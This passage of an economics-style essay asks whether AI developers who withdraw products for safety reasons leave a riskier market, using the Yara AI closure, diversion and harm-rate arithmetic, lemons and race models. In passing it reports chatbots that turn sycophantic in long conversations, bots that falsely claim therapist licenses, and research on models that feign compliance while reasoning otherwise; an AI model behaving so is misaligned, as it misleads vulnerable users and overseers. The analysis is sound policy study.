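# When careful AI developers withdraw, does the remaining market get riskier?

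## What is the worry, and what counts as a careful developer leaving?

AI developers sometimes close an app, shut out children, turn down a contract or keep a new model to themselves because they think the product would hurt people. Each of these is a withdrawal, meaning a supplier's decision to stop offering a product, either entirely or to some users, customers or places. Whether a withdrawal protects anyone depends on where the users go next and how safe they are there.

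### Two chatbots that their founders closed

In November 2025 Joe Braidwood and Richard Stott closed Yara AI, a chatbot for mental health support they had built and run for about a year. Braidwood was a technology executive who had worked at the software company SwiftKey, and Stott is a clinical psychologist. Lazzaro (2025), in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*, put the company's funds at less than $1 million and its users in the "low thousands". The app was free, and the founders cancelled a paid subscription they had been about to launch.

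Yara's team had taken a good deal of care over safety for a start-up of its size. Their second hire came from AI safety work, they had an advisory board of mental health professionals, and they consulted health systems and regulators. They built Yara on models from Anthropic, Google and Meta and avoided OpenAI's, which Braidwood thought were too ready to tell users what they wanted to hear. They gave the model strict written instructions, supervised its behavior automatically and filtered the chats. They also tried to discourage users from forming relationships with the chatbot, which other companies were encouraging. After Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, the team split the product into two modes, one for emotional support and one meant to get a person in crisis off the app and to human help as fast as possible.

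Braidwood announced the closure on LinkedIn, writing that AI could be wonderful for everyday stress or bad sleep but became dangerous when someone in crisis or with deep trauma reached out. He could not reliably tell these people apart. Users do not always know what state they are in, and someone who arrives with ordinary stress can be in real danger later. He also thinks the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is poor at detecting small signs that build up over time.

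Braidwood's other reasons came largely from events elsewhere. He cited the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents blame ChatGPT, and press reports of "AI psychosis", the delusions that some people develop during heavy chatbot use. He also cited an Anthropic paper on models that appear to go along with what people want while reasoning otherwise. The final straw, he told Lazzaro, was OpenAI's disclosure that more than a million people a week express suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT.

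Yara closed partly for lack of money. The company had run out of funds in July, four months before it shut down. Braidwood said that a venture capital fund was interested but that he could not in good conscience pitch to it. The Illinois law made fundraising even harder, and GeekWire reported his complaint that state rules had made AI therapy "effectively uninsurable". Lazzaro also noted, in *What we can learn about mental health and product safety*, an issue of her newsletter Sage Loves Tech, that safety was not the only reason for the closure. Funding was available to founders who wanted it. Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* mentions a competitor, Slingshot, that raised $93 million that same July.

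Braidwood also had a new business to promote. In the month Yara closed, his next company, Glacis, was already testing its product with digital health customers. Glacis sells tamper-proof records showing that an AI system's safety checks actually ran, so the story of an app that nobody could prove safe helps its marketing. His account has also changed. In 2025 he said that nothing alarming had ever happened on Yara. Braidwood (2026), in *We Couldn't Ship Our Own AI*, described a model that did well for ten turns of conversation and then, somewhere between twenty and fifty, became a "yes-machine" that no longer challenged distorted thinking. He wrote that he could not ship it because he could not prove it safe on turn 47, but Yara did have users. The two accounts are compatible if he found the fault in testing before it hurt anyone, and if the version he never shipped was the paid one. Even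 so, it seems safest to say that he had real doubts and no money when he closed Yara, without trying to say which weighed more.

When Yara closed, he released its mode-switching technology, along with templates for putting stricter guardrails on the leading general-purpose chatbots, because people were using those for therapy anyway. A public copy of the templates, *Mental Wellness Conversation Templates*, has set-up steps for Claude and ChatGPT and lists crisis intervention and severe mental illness among the inappropriate uses. In its farewell notice, Yara directed users to crisis lines, support groups and two other AI products, Ash and Wysa, so its founders plainly expected some users to keep talking to an AI.

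In the second, smaller case, Luke Whiting and Max Ockner used Anthropic's Claude in the autumn of 2024 to create a set of AI characters on Instagram, including a math tutor, a life coach and a tarot reader called Iris Winter. Users could chat for free in direct messages until they reached a limit, when the bot sent a link asking for a few dollars to continue. Only the tarot reader showed much promise. According to Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe*, thousands of messages came in, and the founders saw that a significant number of the senders were suffering. Some were close to homelessness, and others spoke of harming themselves. A small group talked to the bot incessantly. Whiting and Ockner had meant the bot as entertainment, and they shut it down.

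### The worry

People who wanted these products still want something like them. "They're not going back," Karin Andrea Stephan, who runs the mental health chatbot Earkick, said of such users in Fortune (2025). If the developers who close are the ones most worried about the risks, their users are left with less worried developers. 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* describes user-made bots that invented license numbers when a reporter asked for their credentials. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) found small companion apps recruiting users whom a stricter platform had turned away, and many of these apps checked age only with a tickbox. On this view, a founder who closes a product out of conscience leaves its users worse off. This assumes that many users move to another product and that the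 other product is more dangerous, and either assumption could be false.

### Four kinds of withdrawal

Yara and Iris Winter are examples of closing a product. A developer can instead exclude one group and keep serving everyone else. In October 2025, Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children (Fortune, 2025). A developer can also refuse a customer, as Google did in 2018 when it decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Or it can hold back a model it could sell. In 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of the large increase in its capabilities, and gave access only to a small number of organizations.

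The differences matter because the people left without the product have different options. Everyone who used a closed app has to find something else or stop. Developers exclude a group because it seems especially at risk, so what happens to that group afterwards matters more. A refused customer is often a single large buyer with the money to hire a competitor or build the product itself. A held-back model has few existing users, so the question is how soon somebody offers an equivalent and what defenders can do in the meantime. The delay can be short. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a public version, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology questions, less than three months later.

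### The terms

The remaining market means the products still available to the same users after a withdrawal. It includes general-purpose chatbots, which were probably the main alternative for Yara's users. Many of the people Yara hoped to attract were already using ChatGPT. The diversion rate is the share of a withdrawn product's users who move to another supplier instead of stopping. If 1,000 people lose an app and 600 of them take up another, the diversion rate is 60%.

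The harm rate is the expected number of harms per user of a product over a given period. The statistic that led Yara to shut down is easily mistaken for one. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This estimate counts people who arrive in distress, whether the chatbot made them worse, helped them or had no effect. OpenAI also reported that a new version of its model behaved as intended in 91% of a set of self-harm conversations, compared with 77% for the previous version. These results are closer to a measure of the product, but OpenAI chose the conversations to be difficult, and a bad answer does not necessarily cause an injury. Calculating a harm rate would require knowing how many users came to harm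 who would not have done so without the product.

Economists call a harm or benefit to someone who is neither buyer nor seller an externality. If a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients suffer harm that the developer didn't count when setting the price and the criminal didn't weigh when deciding to pay it. With a therapy app, most of the danger is to the user, though a suicide devastates a family as well. The distinction matters because buyers have much more reason to avoid products that hurt them than products that hurt strangers.

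Three remedies come up repeatedly in arguments about the remaining market. Certification is a third party's statement, usually requested and paid for by the seller, that a product or firm meets a standard. Braidwood's new company sells something related, a signed record of which checks ran on each AI response, although such a record doesn't show that the checks were any good. A mandatory floor is a minimum level of safety that the law requires of every supplier in a defined class. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, wants one for AI chatbots. She told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that chatbots should meet safety rules before they reach users, as toys, cars, food and medicines do. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. A firm that expects to pay has a reason to take precautions, or to leave the market, before any harm occurs.

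### Why "careful" does not mean safe

Here, a careful developer is one that puts more effort into preventing harm than its rivals do. That effort does not guarantee a safer product. Yara's founders hired a clinician and supervised the model, but by Braidwood's later account it still became agreeable in long conversations, when a vulnerable user most needs it to hold firm.

Even a clean record would not show that so small an app was safe. Suppose Yara had 3,000 users and none came to serious harm. By a standard statistical rule of thumb (divide three by the number of people observed), the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as one in 1,000. The founders also could only have known about harms that somebody noticed. If Yara's users were all active and resembled ChatGPT's, four or five of them would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning in any given week. The number was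 presumably higher among people who had sought out a therapy app.

Even the ranking of developers by effort depends on how effort is measured. Yara probably devoted a larger share of its resources to safety than the big companies do. But OpenAI had more than 170 clinicians working on its models' responses, which Yara could not have paid for with under $1 million. OpenAI also reported over 95% reliability on a set of long conversations it had selected as likely to go wrong. Those are OpenAI's own tests, and nobody appears to have run Yara and ChatGPT on the same ones, so a user who moved from Yara to ChatGPT may have ended up with a more dangerous product or a safer one. Moving to a one-man companion app that did not encrypt its chats probably raised the risk, but that is a guess, because no one has measured the rate of harm.

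Iris Winter fits the definition less well, because the best evidence that its founders were careful is that they closed it. If every developer who leaves counts as careful, the claim that careful developers leave is circular.

### Two questions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two apps have 1,000 users each. The safer app harms two of its users a year and the other harms six, so the average is four per 1,000 and the total is eight. If the safer app closes, the average rises to six per 1,000 wherever its users go. The total depends on where they go. If all 1,000 move to the surviving app, the total rises to 12 a year. If only 100 move and the rest stop using such apps without coming to harm, it falls to between six and seven. The average app on the market is more harmful in both cases, but fewer people are harmed in the second.

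For any withdrawal, we can ask both whether the average remaining product is riskier than the average product was before and whether more people are harmed.

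## When does a withdrawal raise total harm?

A withdrawal raises total harm when the users who move to other suppliers suffer more harm there than all the users together suffered before.

### The condition

Suppose a careful firm has Q users and a harm rate of c, so that its users suffer Q × c harms a year. Its rivals have a harm rate of r. The firm withdraws, a share d of its users divert to the rivals, and the rest stop using such products. If the people who stop face no harm, and nothing else about the market changes, the users who diverted now suffer Q × d × r harms. The change in total harm is

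Q(d·r − c)

Harm therefore rises only when d is greater than c/r. If the rivals' products are three times as dangerous, harm rises when more than a third of the firm's users switch to them. If they are only a quarter more dangerous, more than 80% must switch. If they are no more dangerous, the withdrawal can't raise harm. The firm's reason for leaving doesn't change the calculation, even if it left because buyers couldn't recognize quality, as in George Akerlof's model of the used-car market.

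People who stop may still come to harm, especially if they were in danger before they found the product. Call their harm rate s. The change in total harm is then

Q(d·r + (1 − d)·s − c)

If s < c < r, withdrawal starts to raise harm at a lower diversion rate, (c − s)/(r − s). If s is higher than c, the product was protecting people, and withdrawing it raises harm even if nobody moves to a worse one. All three rates must count harm in the same way. They can include all harm these people suffer, whatever the cause, or only the harm beyond what they would suffer without any product. Under the second method, s is zero by definition, apart from any harm caused by losing the product, and c is negative if the product prevents more harm than it causes.

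### An invented example

A careful firm has 100,000 users and a harm rate of 2 per 10,000 users a year. Its rivals have 300,000 users and a harm rate of 6 per 10,000. Before the careful firm leaves the market, its users suffer 20 harms a year and the rivals' users suffer 180, for a total of 200.

| | People still using a product | Harms a year | Harms per 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the withdrawal | 400,000 | 200 | 5 |
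| After, if 80% divert | 380,000 | 228 | 6 |
| After, if 20% divert | 320,000 | 192 | 6 |

A withdrawal can make the remaining market riskier on average and still reduce total harm. As in the earlier example with two apps, the average rises in both cases, here from 5 to 6 per 10,000, but total harm rises by 28 in one and falls by 8 in the other.

The result depends on how much harm people suffer after they stop using the product. If they suffer 1 harm per 10,000, the reduction at 20% diversion disappears and the total is 200 again. If they suffer 3 per 10,000, more than they did with the product, the total is 210 even at 0% diversion.

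Climate economists do the same arithmetic when one region cuts its emissions and production moves elsewhere. The leakage rate is the increase in emissions elsewhere as a share of the cut. Here it equals d·r/c, which is 240% in the first case and 60% in the second. Above 100%, a cut in one region raises the world total. The UN climate panel's *Fourth Assessment Report* (IPCC, 2007) cites one set of estimates between 6% and 17% and another, by Babiker, between 25% and 130%. Babiker's higher figures come partly from assuming that buyers treat the products as identical, which in the AI case would mean a high diversion rate. The report also cites studies that consider leakage above 100% unlikely in practice. That is only mildly reassuring about AI, because one AI product could be many times more dangerous than another.

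### Which users move, and what happens to the rest

The formula treats users as interchangeable, but total harm depends on the diversion rate among the people at risk. Suppose all 20 of the careful firm's harms fall on 10,000 especially vulnerable users, and the rivals' products are three times as dangerous to those same people. If 8,000 of them divert, along with 12,000 of the other 90,000 users, the overall diversion rate is only 20%. But the vulnerable users who moved suffer 48 harms, and total harm is 228, the same as if 80% of all users had diverted.

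That rate could well be higher than average, since people who depend heavily on a chatbot have the most reason to look for another. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) quotes a user who repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and still could not stop. Other users in the study did better by taking up drawing, gaming or writing stories, or spending time with people they knew. This suggests that s can be low, though these users had decided to quit.

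Someone whose chatbot disappears has made no such decision. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) describes research by Banks on the closure of the companion app Soulmate AI. Some users saw the loss as a technical deletion and others as the death of a person. A partial withdrawal can also disrupt people's lives. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) classifies Character.AI's ban on under-18s as one such disruption. This kind of grief belongs in s if it is serious enough to count as a harm.

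A withdrawal can reduce total harm without improving the overall outcome. In the example with 20% diversion, 80,000 people give up a product and total harm falls by 8, or one fewer harm for every 10,000 people who stop. That seems worthwhile if the harms are suicides and the product was a pastime, but probably not if the harms are mild and the product helped people sleep.

### How rivals respond

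So far the rivals have gone on exactly as before. If they become more or less careful after the withdrawal, the change affects their existing users as well as the new arrivals. With R existing users and a harm rate that moves from r to r′, the change in total harm (with s back at zero) is

Q(d·r′ − c) + R(r′ − r)

The rivals in the example have three times as many users as the firm that left, so small changes in their behavior have a large effect on total harm. At 20% diversion, the reduction in total harm disappears if the rivals' harm rate rises by about 4%, from 6 to 6.25 per 10,000. At 80% diversion, their harm rate would have to fall by about 12% to cancel the increase in total harm.

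Economic theory does not predict whether the remaining firms will become more or less careful when a competitor leaves. *Competition, product safety, and product liability* (Chen and Hua, 2015) models a market in which firms sell differing products and a reputation for safety brings in business. An additional competitor reduces what each firm gains from its reputation, but it also reduces what each firm could save by cutting back on safety. A competitor's departure should therefore strengthen both the incentive to be careful and the incentive to cut back.

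Models of a race to build very powerful AI give more definite results on how the number of competitors affects risk. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that extra teams can increase the danger, because each team is tempted to skimp on safety to finish first. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms shifts it toward speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. By that logic, the race is safer with one firm fewer. But UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, reports that in the same model, if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too. When such a firm leaves, the race loses a competitor, which lowers the risk, but the other firms lose a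 reason to slow down, which raises it. Either effect could be larger. Neither has much bearing on a closed therapy app, because its competitors are not racing for a single enormous prize.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some idea of how people behave in such a race. Participants played in pairs and chose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step. An Unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

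If companies behaved like the study's players, the effect of a careful firm's withdrawal would depend on its position in the race when it left. Rivals would partly follow a careful leader's example, but its lead would also push them to take risks. I would not put much weight on this, because the patterns came from exploratory analysis after the study's preregistered hypotheses had failed, and no player could leave the race.

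### New suppliers, lost research and public warnings

New suppliers can raise the diversion rate by advertising to users who lost their product in a withdrawal, as some small companion apps have done. They can also attract people who had never used such a product. In the example, at 20% diversion, about 13,000 new users at the rivals' harm rate would cancel the reduction in harm from the withdrawal. But a new supplier could also be safer than the existing ones. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve matters in some circumstances.

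A developer that leaves may stop producing safety research and lose its influence over industry standards. How much harm this does depends on whether others were using the research or following the standards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is limited evidence of how well these work over the long term. Some of a developer's safety work can remain available after it leaves. Yara released its mode-switching technology and safety templates when it closed, though it would not be there to improve them.

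A withdrawal can itself do some good if it persuades users to be wary or regulators to act. At 80% diversion, the extra 28 harms would disappear if the developer's warning led about 47,000 of the rivals' 380,000 users to stop, assuming again that stopping is harmless. A small start-up's announcement is unlikely to persuade that many people, but a well-known company's might, particularly if the company published the test results that worried it.

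### Leaving or staying to press for change

A developer worried about its industry could stay and try to improve it instead of withdrawing. The economist Albert Hirschman named these options "voice" and "exit" in 1970. *Effective Voice* (2020) explains that exit, for Hirschman, meant that customers stop buying or members leave, and voice meant that they complain to management or some other authority. He thought some kinds of exit weaken voice and others strengthen it.

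*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) models the choice between exit and voice for people who invest in polluting companies or buy from them. Each dirty firm does harm worth h to society and could prevent it by paying a fixed cost, k. Society gains from the clean-up if h is greater than k. Each investor gives other people's welfare a weight, λ, from zero (purely selfish) to one (valuing it as much as their own).

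Voice in this model is a binding shareholder vote. An investor with a tiny stake pays a tiny part of k but gives weight λ to the net benefit to everyone else, which is almost all of h − k. As the stake shrinks toward zero, any λ above zero is enough for the investor to vote for a worthwhile clean-up. So if most shareholders care even slightly about other people, the vote gives the best result for society.

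Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have spent $19 million on incineration to avoid pollution with a social cost of $350 million. Incineration would have cost an investor with a diversified $500,000 portfolio about 19 cents. It would have cost an owner of 20% of the company $3.8 million, and that owner would have preferred to pollute unless λ was above roughly 0.01.

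Exit means selling the shares of dirty firms or boycotting their products. If enough people do it, dirty firms lose value and some of them clean up. But selfish investors buy the shares that others sell, so the number of clean firms rises less than proportionally with the number of people who leave. Leaving is also costly for each person. Let λ be the weight an investor puts on other people's welfare, h the harm a dirty firm does, and k the cost of cleaning it up. If λh is below three-quarters of k for even the most responsible investors, nobody leaves and no firm changes. With DuPont's figures, λ would have to be at least 0.04 for anyone to leave. Exit can also make society worse off. Because the private cost of leaving differs from the social cost of cleaning up, some firms may clean up even when doing so costs more than the harm it prevents.

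Exit works better than voice when most investors are purely selfish, because a shareholder vote then achieves nothing, while a determined minority that exits may still change how some firms behave. Exit also spreads news better, because the press can report each famous name that joins. Voice is useless to small shareholders when one person controls most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Facebook.

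### What carries over to developers

The idea of replacement carries over well to AI. Selfish investors buy the shares that responsible ones sell, much as less careful developers take on the users that a careful one gives up. In both cases, the effect of leaving depends on how readily others replace those who leave. The model is about externalities, so it fits AI-assisted hacking better than a therapy app.

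But in the model, the people who leave are investors and customers of dirty firms. A careful developer that closes is more like a clean firm shutting down, which never happens in the model. Firms in the model also produce a fixed amount, so they can't expand to serve a departed competitor's customers, as an AI company often can by renting more computers. Finally, everyone in the model knows h and k, but nobody has good figures for c or r.

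The vote is the hardest part of the model to apply to AI developers. Voice works so well in the model because a majority can bind the minority. A developer that stays in the market can lobby, publish research and set an example, but it cannot outvote its competitors. The closest equivalent to a binding vote for a whole industry is a law. *Exit versus Voice* therefore doesn't show that careful developers do more good by staying. It better supports the case for shareholders keeping their stakes in an AI company and voting for more care, provided that no founder controls the votes.

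Two of the paper's side arguments seem more useful here. First, when anyone can start a firm, investors will not fund a founder who plans to sacrifice profit, but an established firm has already paid its start-up costs and has some profit to give up. An established developer may therefore be able to stay in the market and remain careful where a start-up like Yara cannot. Second, a dirty employer may have to clean up if enough workers refuse to work for it and it has no competitors for their labor. Developers who refuse a customer might have similar power if they are the only ones able to do the job and they all refuse. Google's decision not to renew Project Maven was much weaker because it was only one company's refusal.

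More recent evidence gives another reason not to rely on financial pressure. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) found that polluting firms pollute more when raising money becomes more expensive, while clean firms hardly change when it becomes cheaper. When an AI developer withdraws, however, its rivals gain customers and probably revenue. If careless AI companies respond to money as polluting firms do, the extra revenue might make them slightly more careful, but nobody seems to have tested this.

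### What one would have to measure

Economists who study mergers have methods for estimating d. In *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, Conlon and Mortimer (2021) define a diversion ratio as the fraction of people leaving one product who switch to a particular substitute. The sum of these ratios across all other suppliers' substitutes is d. Researchers can estimate the ratios from price changes, from the removal of products or by asking customers for their second choice. In an earlier version (2019), Conlon and Mortimer distinguish small price rises from discontinued products. A small price rise drives away the least attached customers, while a closure forces out everyone, including the people who most want a replacement. Closures and bans are therefore the better guide to the effects of withdrawal. Researchers have measured some diversion after closures and bans of adult websites.

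The simplest version of the condition needs only the ratio between c and r, which could be roughly estimated by running the same tests on both products. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examined 2,550 conversations in which a user with suicidal thoughts turned down a suggestion to seek help and later changed the subject. The share in which the chatbot recommended help again ranged from 1.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 99.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The choice of replacement could therefore matter a great deal, so r should be an average over the products users move to, weighted by how many go to each.

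These percentages don't measure rates of harm, and the chatbots would rank differently on a different test. The four Claude models in the study rarely recommended outside help after a refusal but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply. Nobody knows whether recommending outside help or asking about safety prevents more deaths.

Counting actual harms would avoid that problem but would take a very large study. Researchers would have to follow about 40,000 users of each product for a year to distinguish a rate of 2 per 10,000 from one of 6 per 10,000 with the usual statistical confidence. The two groups would also need to be equally vulnerable at the start, or researchers might blame a product for harm caused by its users' existing vulnerability.

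How rivals respond is even harder to measure. Researchers could run the same safety tests on the remaining products before and after a withdrawal, but AI companies update their models so often that any change might have another cause. Comparing the results with those for similar products in a market that no careful firm had left would help isolate the effect of the withdrawal. The tests would have to start before the withdrawal, but developers seldom announce one far in advance.

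## Why might the careful firms be the ones to leave?

The arithmetic so far assumed that the firm that leaves has a lower harm rate than its rivals. If exits were unrelated to safety, there would be no particular reason to expect a riskier market afterwards. But there are some reasons to expect careful firms to leave first. Buyers may not pay for care that they cannot see, and firms that think a risk is small are more likely to keep taking it. Care also takes time, which puts careful firms at a disadvantage if firms are racing.

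### Used cars

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how bad used cars, which Americans call lemons, can drive good ones off the market. Owners learn over time whether their car is any good. Buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price, which depends on the average quality of the cars for sale.

Suppose five owners value their cars at $2,000, $4,000, $6,000, $8,000 and $10,000, and buyers value each car at 20% more than its owner does. If buyers knew the quality of each car, all five would sell. But buyers who can't tell the cars apart will pay only 20% more than the average owner's valuation, or $7,200, so the owners of the two best cars keep them. The average of the remaining three is $4,000, so buyers now offer $4,800, and the owner of the $6,000 car drops out too. The average then falls to $3,000 and the offer to $3,600, so the owner of the $4,000 car also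 drops out, and only the worst car sells.

In Akerlof's example, used cars range evenly in quality from zero to two, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does. At any price p, owners offer only the cars worth less than p to them. Those cars have an average quality of p/2, so buyers will pay only three-quarters of p, and no car sells at any price. Economists call this adverse selection, where good suppliers leave a market because buyers cannot observe quality. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which awarded Akerlof a share of that year's Nobel prize in economics, considered his article probably the most important on the economics of information.

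The collapse happens because owners know more about their cars than buyers do. Akerlof showed that if both sides had the same rough idea of each car's quality, the cars would still sell.

### Safety in place of quality

Suppose five firms each offer a chatbot to the same number of users. Users who knew a product's harm rate would pay $5 more for care than it costs to provide.

| Harms per 10,000 users a year | Yearly cost per user | What an informed user would pay |
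|---|---|---|
| 2 | $120 | $125 |
| 4 | $100 | $105 |
| 6 | $80 | $85 |
| 8 | $60 | $65 |
| 10 | $40 | $45 |

Users who know only the average harm rate, 6 per 10,000, will pay $85. The two safest firms can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave. The average rises to 8, the price falls to $65, and the firm with costs of $80 leaves as well. The average is now 9, so users pay only $55, and the firm with costs of $60 leaves. The only product left harms 10 users in every 10,000, although users would have paid the full cost of one that was five times as safe. Macedoni (2021) reached a similar result in a model of international trade, in which high-quality firms exit and only the lowest-quality firms export.

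Akerlof also pointed out that when buyers judge a product by the average for its type, one seller's good work mostly benefits the other sellers. Yara may have had this problem. Illinois banned AI therapy in general, so the company's own precautions did little to help it raise money.

### Leland's doctors

In *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979), Hayne Leland extended the model to professional services to examine when licensing would help. The blog Healthcare Economist explains it using doctors as an example. Patients cannot tell good doctors from bad, so all doctors charge the same fee. Better doctors give up more by practicing because they could earn more in other work.

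Suppose that doctors' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Patients would pay $200,000 a year times a doctor's quality, and a doctor could earn $200,000 times the square of that quality in another job. If every doctor practiced, average quality would be 0.5 and each would earn $100,000, but the best could earn almost $200,000 elsewhere. They leave, pay falls, and more follow. The process stops when the better half have left. The market survives, but average quality has halved to 0.25. Pay is then $50,000, which is exactly what the best remaining doctor could earn elsewhere. A good doctor who stayed would raise average quality and therefore everyone's pay, but would receive only a tiny part of the benefit.

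Leland showed that quality generally declines somewhat in such markets. But Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, found that quality need not be too low if better suppliers give up less by staying.

AI developers could fit either pattern. People who can build a careful product often have other options, as Braidwood did. Care can also cost a large firm much less per user. A safety team costing $500,000 a year adds $167 per user to an app with 3,000 users and five cents to one with ten million. Small careful firms should therefore face the most cost pressure to leave.

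### How well the lemons model fits AI

Someone who talks to a chatbot during a crisis may never know whether another one would have helped more, whereas a car's owner eventually finds out whether it is a lemon. Users may even prefer the worse product. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes research in which developers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, with little change in their scores on standard tests. Users are unlikely to give a firm much credit for avoiding such errors.

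But the downward spiral also requires users to notice that the average product has become worse and to pay less for it. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this. Over ten rounds, participants could hand decisions to any of ten AI systems, some of which were lemons. When they had no information about the systems, they used AI too little if lemons were rare and too much if lemons were common. They learned only slightly from experience. Showing them each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons.

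The systems in this experiment differed in accuracy, not safety, and no supplier could leave, so it tests only the buyers' part of the model. Still, if real users are as slow to adjust as the buyers in the experiment, prices will not fall as they do in the table. A careful firm would make less money than its careless rivals but might still cover its costs.

Developers don't know exactly how safe their products are either. Bengio and colleagues write that developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave, or give firm, measurable assurances that it will not cause harm. In Akerlof's model, the market doesn't collapse if sellers know as little about quality as buyers do. But developers do know how much they spend on care, so the firms that spend the most still have a reason to leave. Whether their exit makes the remaining market less safe depends on whether that spending made their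 products safer.

If the harms in the table fell on strangers, users would pay the same for all five chatbots, so the $40 firm could undercut the others even if everyone knew its harm rate. Careful firms would still be at a disadvantage, but giving users better information would no longer help those firms. Some customers, such as criminal hackers, would even pay extra for a less careful model that doesn't refuse.

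The lemons model fits least well when a developer leaves for reasons of conscience. Akerlof's car owners would sell if buyers offered more. Braidwood left even though, by his own account, a fund was interested, and Google gave up a contract it could have renewed. Such exits can still make the average remaining product riskier. But they don't reduce what users will pay the next most careful firm, unless the news makes people distrust the whole market, so one exit need not lead to another. Paying more for care could help a firm that can't afford to be careful, but it might not bring back one that thinks no version of its product is safe enough.

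### Selection by belief

Developers who leave for reasons of conscience tend to be the ones who think the danger is greatest. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyzed a similar pattern in groups whose members all want to do good. Any member can take an action that affects everyone, and each will act only if they believe it does more good than harm, but each may misjudge its value. If the action is harmful, one member who is too optimistic about it can cause the harm alone, and larger groups are more likely to include such a member.

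Let V be the true value of the action, N the number of members, and F(x) the probability that a member's error is no greater than x. The probability that at least one member acts is

1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. One member alone would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one member does so is about 50% with four members and 82% with ten, even though nobody in the model is selfish or reckless.

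Suppose that five developers sell similar chatbots with a true harm rate of 6 per 10,000, and that each would withdraw if it believed the rate was above 5. Their estimates are 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9, which are right on average. The three with the highest estimates withdraw. The two that stay have an average estimate of 3.5, well below the true rate.

Now suppose the true rate is 4 and the errors are the same size, so the estimates are 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. Two developers withdraw because they overestimate the risk, even though the product meets their own standard. The average estimate among the three that stay is 2.3, which is still too low. A developer's exit therefore doesn't prove that its product was too dangerous.

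The five chatbots are equally dangerous, so these exits alone don't raise the average harm rate. The rate rises only if developers who expect less harm also take fewer precautions, which seems likely but is a further assumption.

The exits also give a false picture of expert opinion. With a true rate of 6, the original five developers would have voted three to two against selling the product, but the two that remain would both vote for it. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem with their own proposal that people who could act alone should hold a vote and accept the result. People who decided early that a project was a bad idea may never have gained the ability to carry it out, so they would have no vote.

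They also suggest a remedy that needs no vote. Each member should ask what would probably be true if everyone else thought the action harmful, and demand stronger evidence before going ahead. In one example with four members, each should act only if it estimates the action's value to be above 1, rather than 0. Likewise, a developer that sees careful rivals withdraw should treat their judgment as some evidence that it has underestimated the risk.

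The opposite error can occur when everyone's cooperation is necessary, because the most pessimistic member can then block a good project. A developer can do this by holding back a model nobody else can build, but not by holding back one of many companion apps.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but thought institutions often limit the damage. A researcher who is too hopeful about a new malaria drug does little harm, because the drug is later tested for side effects. He expected the problem to be worst with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies, and thought future AI would combine all three. He was less worried about small companies, because governments can more easily use regulation to remove their products after the fact. By that reasoning, the curse matters more for the most powerful models than for therapy apps.

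Going ahead when others object is sometimes right. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record doesn't clearly favor conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues would presumably have disapproved. But Bostrom and colleagues also say that people may remember such successes better than the failures.

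### Selection by competition

Even when developers agree about the danger, care may make them too slow to compete. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

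If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, every team chooses

s = μ/(e·n)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. When μ and e are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity reduces the risk with five teams to 60%.

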